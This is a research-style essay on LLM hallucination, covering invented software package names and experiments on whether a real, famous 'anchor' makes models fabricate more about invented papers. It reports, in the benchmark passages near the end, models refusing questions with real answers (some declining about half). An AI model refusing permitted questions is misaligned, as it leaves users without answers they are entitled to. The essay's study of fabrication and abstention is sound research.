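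A registry can also keep a name after removing the harmful package behind it. Churilov found that 13 npm names the models had suggested once hosted malware and now led to placeholders. A check that tests only whether a name exists would accept all of them.

Checking names against a registry can also make a real package look invented, because the name in a program's code may differ from the name in the registry. Python programmers install `PyYAML` but write `import yaml`. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of shared hallucinations because they came from correct code with this mismatch. Modules that come with a language cause a similar problem, since they don't appear in its registry. Djire and colleagues found that counting these modules as invented had raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

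A package name that is invented for one programming language may be real in another. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes a request to Llama 3.1 8B for Python packages that work with European weather data. The model listed real packages, such as `cffi` and `iris`, alongside others that don't exist in Python, including `ecmwfr`, which is a weather-data package for R. The paper treats such mistakes as a poorly drawn boundary between valid and invalid names rather than a lack of knowledge, and `ecmwfr` fits that description well.

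Giving the model registry information before it answers is less reliable than checking afterward. In Djire and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, retrieval lowered the rate of invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. When the prompts contained planted names, retrieval and having the model repeatedly review its own answer worked better than the methods that only changed how the model chose each word. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the output as the model generates it and is meant to eliminate invented packages entirely.

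A package check can't catch `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h`, because OpenSSL is real. Detecting an invented part requires checking the library's contents. *Hallucination Inspector* does this by identifying the class a piece of code uses and looking up its functions and constants in the documentation. Without such a tool, a C programmer would normally discover the missing header when the program failed to compile. The invented package is the greater security risk, because anyone could publish `dotenv-vault-lite`, while an outsider can't add a header to OpenSSL without the project's approval.

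## Does the real anchor raise fabrication? Comparing the cases

The results for C headers and npm packages suggest that a real anchor might make an invented part easier to reject, while the Karpathy example suggests the opposite. Several things differed at once in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of the anchor.

The claim is that replacing an invented anchor with a real one raises the fabrication rate when the wording, the relation and the invented part stay the same. For example, a researcher would ask which journal published "Counting Machinery and Memory", crediting it to Turing in one version and to Tillivane in the other. The claim is about the average over many such pairs, so the real anchor could raise the rate for some titles and lower it for others.

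### What the cases compare

| Case | What varied | What else differed or was missing | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (Lindsey and colleagues) | A well-known or a little-known author | Two researchers, no planted title | Familiar name raises fabrication |
| Businesses and events (Bang and colleagues) | How familiar the real place was | Different invented names, conflicting accounts of the result | Unclear |
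| Meetings that never happened (*HALoGEN*) | Only the model, since every question named two real people | No invented people for comparison | Some models almost never fabricate despite real anchors |
| False dissents (Dahl and colleagues) | Supreme Court or appeals court | Judges, cases and how much people write about them | Familiar anchor lowers fabrication in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Orthodontics (Allaf and Ozcan) | Invented thing as the subject or as a detail | Topics and scoring rules | Does not test the anchor |
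| False facts about people (Zhu and colleagues) | How closely the false object was tied to the subject | Type of object | Closer tie raises errors |
| Pairs of scientists (Hu and colleagues) | Fame of the two candidates | Nothing invented, no option to abstain | Fame lowers errors |
| Software (Dasu and colleagues) | Invented package or invented part of a library | Programming language, task and plausibility of the name | Real library may lower fabrication |

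Only the researcher example clearly favors the claim. The court, scientist and software comparisons lean against it, but each has an obvious alternative explanation.

The results may conflict because the effect of a real anchor depends on how much the model has learned about it beyond the name. Claude recognized Karpathy but apparently hadn't recalled any of his papers, whereas models have probably learned a great deal about Einstein and the Supreme Court.

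### Four explanations and their predictions

**Recognition.** If a familiar name switches off a model's default refusal, a real anchor should make fabrication more likely when the model recognizes the name but has learned little about the person's work. A real author the model doesn't recognize should have the same effect as Tillivane.

There is good evidence that recognition can control refusal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found their recognition directions using a base model, then used them to change when the chat version refused. This suggests that chat training made use of a signal that already existed. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that weakening such a signal in Gemma-4-12B raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and strengthening it lowered refusals about unknown ones from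 73% to zero.

These experiments changed the signal artificially. They don't show that Turing's name in an ordinary question would have a similar effect on a model's answer about an invented paper.

If recognition raises fabrication by switching off refusals, the effect should also be limited to models that sometimes abstain. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested Pythia models, which predict text and have no chat training. They replaced real subjects with invented ones of similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for the cyclist Allan Peiper, and kept the rest of the sentence. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a classifier could tell real from invented subjects using the model's internal activity, scoring above 0.9 where 0.5 is chance. The models still strongly preferred specific completions for both, even when a vaguer one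 would have been true.

A real anchor may also give the model associations it can use to make up an answer. If so, fabrication should be more common when the invented part fits the anchor well.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, identified errors that depend on associations with the subject. They had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. They classed an error as driven by association if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. "Chicago" would be an example, because Obama's name often appears with that city. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were of this kind. Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern in text resembling training data, where the wrong answer appeared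 alongside the subject more often than the right one did in 20% to 40% of errors.

"In which journal did Turing publish it?" and "In which journal did Tillivane publish it?" both presuppose that the paper exists. If presupposition alone explained fabrication, the two questions should produce equal amounts of it. The many results showing that loaded questions cause more fabrication than direct ones therefore don't support the claim that a real anchor raises fabrication. Presupposition could still matter in combination with the anchor, if models accept an unknown paper more easily from a known author, as people seem to.

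A model that has learned the full list of an anchor's works or attributes should reject an invented addition. If so, models should fabricate less about a third Harper Lee novel than about a novel by an invented author. The scientist comparison is loosely consistent with this, since models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

### Why fabrication might peak at middling fame

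Recognition and closed inventories push in opposite directions as an anchor becomes more famous. A simple formula shows how they could combine:

fabrication rate = *a* × (1 − *k*)

Here *a* is the share of probes where the name is familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer, and *k* is the share of those attempts where it has learned enough to reject the invented part. Both should rise with the entity's fame. The figures below are illustrative.

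| Anchor | *a* | *k* | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented author | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Obscure real author | 30% | 5% | 29% |
| Moderately known author | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Famous author with two books | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| Famous author with 600 papers | 95% | 30% | 67% |

With these figures, fabrication peaks at moderate fame only if famous authors have short, well-documented lists of works. If they are prolific, fabrication keeps rising with fame. An experiment that compared only Harper Lee with an invented novelist would find almost no difference, even though recognition has a large effect on fabrication about moderately known authors.

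No study has measured this curve while keeping the invented part fixed, but several have measured parts of it for ordinary questions. Li and Shi found that refusals were common for groups of little-recognized entities and close to zero for universally known ones, so *a* probably rises with fame. Some of the models they tested never refused, and for those *a* would be 100% whatever the anchor.

There is also some evidence that *k* could rise. Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish people and places into ten groups by Wikipedia page views. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time for the least viewed group and 68% for the most viewed. But Qwen3-14B reached only 16% for the most viewed group, so a model may have learned little about an anchor that is famous in Poland. A model that can identify a person may also be unable to list everything they wrote.

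Recognition seems to improve faster than detailed knowledge as models get better. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for a short overview of a real entity and three facts about it. When small models attempted an answer, they described the wrong thing altogether 55% of the time, compared with 12% for large commercial models. In the remaining answers, the share of facts that were wrong or missing fell by only about 25 percentage points, to just over a quarter. Large models may therefore recognize many anchors without knowing enough about them to reject an invented part.

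The results of Cheang and colleagues show how much abstention could change the relationship between a subject's popularity and the error rate. Llama 3 8B had to complete every sentence. Its total error rate fell from 95% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular, while errors driven by association rose from 1% to 14%. If the model had declined to complete 90% of the sentences about the least popular subjects and none of those about the most popular, its total error rate would have risen with popularity, from 9.5% to 48%.

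*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) found that models struggled with niche real papers and artworks but abstained more on wholly fabricated ones. This fits the rising part of the curve, though a question about a real paper, unlike a hybrid probe, has a true answer.

In medical coding, hallucination showed no clear relation with familiarity. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of −0.04 between how often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models gave it a hallucinated code. This is evidence against a steady rise or fall, but not against a peak, because a curve that rises and then falls can also have a correlation near zero. Frequency in hospital notes may also be a poor guide to frequency in training text.

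The relationship between fame and fabrication may differ between models. Brzezinka's familiarity signal rose gradually with popularity in Bielik-11B. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, it separated real names from invented ones but hardly changed between obscure and famous real names. If refusal follows that signal, fabrication might rise gradually with fame in Bielik, but in Gemma it might jump as soon as the anchor is real.

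### Pairing the questions

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, from November 2026, shows a good way to pair questions for a direct test. The researchers started with 1,000 factual questions and had the model Kimi-K3 replace one real entity in each with a fictional one of the same type. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" They then used automatic rules and a second check by Kimi-K3 to remove pairs in which the new entity might exist, the new question read badly, or more than the entity had changed, which left 767 pairs.

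The researchers averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between real and fictional versions across 64 pairs. Adding or subtracting this average difference made the model abstain more or less. The effect was consistently smaller when they used real and fictional questions from separate collections, probably because those questions also differed in topic and phrasing. This result concerns internal activity, but differences in topic and phrasing could also distort a comparison of fabrication rates.

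The study doesn't test whether a real anchor raises fabrication, but some of its fictional questions are hybrids. "Who plays Susie Trenton in 'When We First Met'?" is about an invented character in a real film, while the question about *Starlight Reverie* has no real anchor. Someone could sort the 767 pairs by whether a real anchor remains and compare the fabrication rates. This would be an easy first check but a weak test, because the questions in the two groups would also cover different relations.

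A proper test has to vary the author and the title separately, as the four Turing and Tillivane questions do. A researcher could write 200 invented titles and pair each with three real authors in the same field (one famous, one moderately known and one obscure) and one invented author. Asking the same question about each pair would give 600 hybrid probes and 200 wholly invented ones.

The 600 matched controls would be questions about a real paper by each real author. In another 600 questions, those real papers would be credited to invented authors, to test whether a real paper also works as an anchor. Each model would get 2,000 questions in total.

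The researcher should base the levels of fame on which names each model recognizes. Obscure authors matter because a model may treat a real name it doesn't recognize just like an invented one. If a model fabricates as much about obscure authors as about invented ones, but more about famous ones, familiarity is the likely cause. If it fabricates more about obscure authors than about invented ones, the reason may be that the invented names look less natural.

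To reduce that problem, the invented names should resemble the real ones in length and background. Brzezinka chose invented names so that the number of word pieces was almost useless for telling them from real ones, with a score of 0.50 to 0.57. Lu and colleagues had a model rate 3,000 invented names on qualities such as how real they looked. The kind of fact requested still predicted fabrication after they adjusted for those ratings, so even when the names are matched, the questions should ask for the same kind of fact.

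How well a title fits its author is harder to match, because Karpathy's name suggests a field and an invented name doesn't. Adding "the computer scientist" before every author's name would give the invented author a field too. Crediting each author with a second title from an unrelated field would then test whether the association between author and topic matters. If a famous author's name increases fabrication only for titles that fit the field, recognition alone can't explain the effect.

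A real author's name may also make the answer easier to guess, as Turing's does for the journal *Mind*. Srinivas and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing clues such as "Australian" from questions whose answer was a place in Australia. A researcher can't remove Turing's name without removing the anchor, but could ask for the paper's first page number as well as its journal, since the page number is hard to guess from his name. An effect that appeared for journals but not for page numbers would suggest that the real name matters because it makes the answer easier to guess.

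### How large a test would need to be

Suppose that a model fabricates on 30% of 200 hybrid probes and 18% of 200 wholly invented ones. These figures are illustrative, not a prediction. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its standard error, treating the two sets as independent, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) ≈ 0.042

The 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about 4 to 20 points. The result would support the claim for that model, but the true effect could be small or very large. With only 50 probes of each kind, the interval would run from about −5 to 29 points, so the same difference could easily be due to chance.

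Using the same titles in both sets can make the estimate more precise, because some titles mislead a model whoever the author is. In the example, the model fabricates on 60 hybrids and 36 wholly invented probes. Suppose 30 titles mislead it in both versions. Then 30 mislead it only with the real author and 6 only with the invented one. The standard error of a paired comparison is

√((0.15 + 0.03 − 0.12²)/200) ≈ 0.029

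and the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points. Asking 20 titles ten times each would not be equivalent, since repeated answers about one title say little about how the model would respond to others.

A peak would require models to fabricate more about moderately known authors than about either obscure or famous ones. Each comparison needs its own interval, and the famous group should be split into authors with short and long publication lists. Otherwise, a fall in fabrication for Harper Lee and a rise for a prolific chemist could cancel out.

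### What wholly invented probes miss

Even if the experiment found no difference in average fabrication rates, hybrid probes would still detect failures that wholly invented ones can't. Suppose one model declines whenever it doesn't recognize the author's name and otherwise usually answers, while another tries to check whether the author wrote the paper. Their scores might look like this.

| Illustrative result | Declines unfamiliar names | Checks author and paper |
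|---|---|---|
| Fabricates about an invented author's invented paper | 0% | 10% |
| Fabricates about a famous author's invented paper | 40% | 10% |
| Declines a question about an obscure author's real paper | 100% | 40% |

The model that declines unfamiliar names would get a perfect score and rank first on a benchmark of wholly invented probes. But it fabricates about famous authors on the hybrid probes and also refuses questions with real answers on the matched controls.

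A model can have a low fabrication rate mainly because it is willing to abstain. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right entity in 38.8% of their responses, but Llama described the wrong thing in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini declined to answer about half the questions, although every question was about something real. Such models might do well on wholly invented probes because they are cautious in general.

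Refusal training may also work better for some errors than others. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of a model to refuse questions that had produced errors unrelated to the subject, and it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. A version trained on errors driven by association refused only 33% of the corresponding questions. Teaching a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names could therefore leave many errors about familiar ones.

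Web search may create a similar gap. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots abstain on nonexistent names, probably because it found no matches. A search for an invented Turing paper would find many pages about Turing, and the model would then have to detect that none of them mentions the paper. Real but irrelevant documents can also lead to new errors, as they did with the legal research tools.

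Hybrid questions can also arise during a conversation that began with something wholly invented. When Dasu and colleagues asked about the nonexistent npm package `@secure-io/sanitize`, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest fabrication rate of their 17 models, described it as a Microsoft library. A user who then asked which Microsoft team maintains the package would be asking a hybrid question without realizing it. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations increased in later turns of a conversation as earlier errors carried over, so how a model responds to such a follow-up matters in practice.

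### What hybrid probes cost

Hybrid probes are harder to build than wholly invented ones, because an invented title credited to a prolific author may turn out to be real. Mistaking real titles for invented ones can create a false difference between the two kinds of probe. Suppose the true fabrication rate is 18% for both, but 10 of the 200 hybrid titles are real papers. If the model answers all 10 correctly and the grader counts those answers as fabrication, the measured rate for hybrids rises to about 22%. That 4-point rise would account for a third of the 12-point difference in the earlier example. The error would be largest for prolific authors, for whom recognition also predicts the most fabrication.

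Graders can also mistake a correct denial for excessive caution. "I can't find that paper among her publications" may look evasive when the question is about a well-known scientist. Dasu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their grader a one-sentence explanation of why each request was impossible. The grader's main verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a test sample.

Without clear rules, graders can score the same refusals very differently. Brzezinka had two models judge a sample of Gemma-4-12B's answers about real entities. Claude Opus 4.8 marked 37% correct and GPT-5.2 marked 20%, mainly because Claude usually counted an explicit refusal as correct. A difference of that size could hide or exaggerate the effect of an anchor.

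When an inventory is open, such as a prolific author's list of papers, even perfect grading can penalize an honest model. A model that hasn't learned the full list should reply "I can't confirm that paper" to both an invented title and a real but obscure one. That reply counts as a success on the hybrid probe but as excess caution on the matched control, so the model can't get a perfect score on both.
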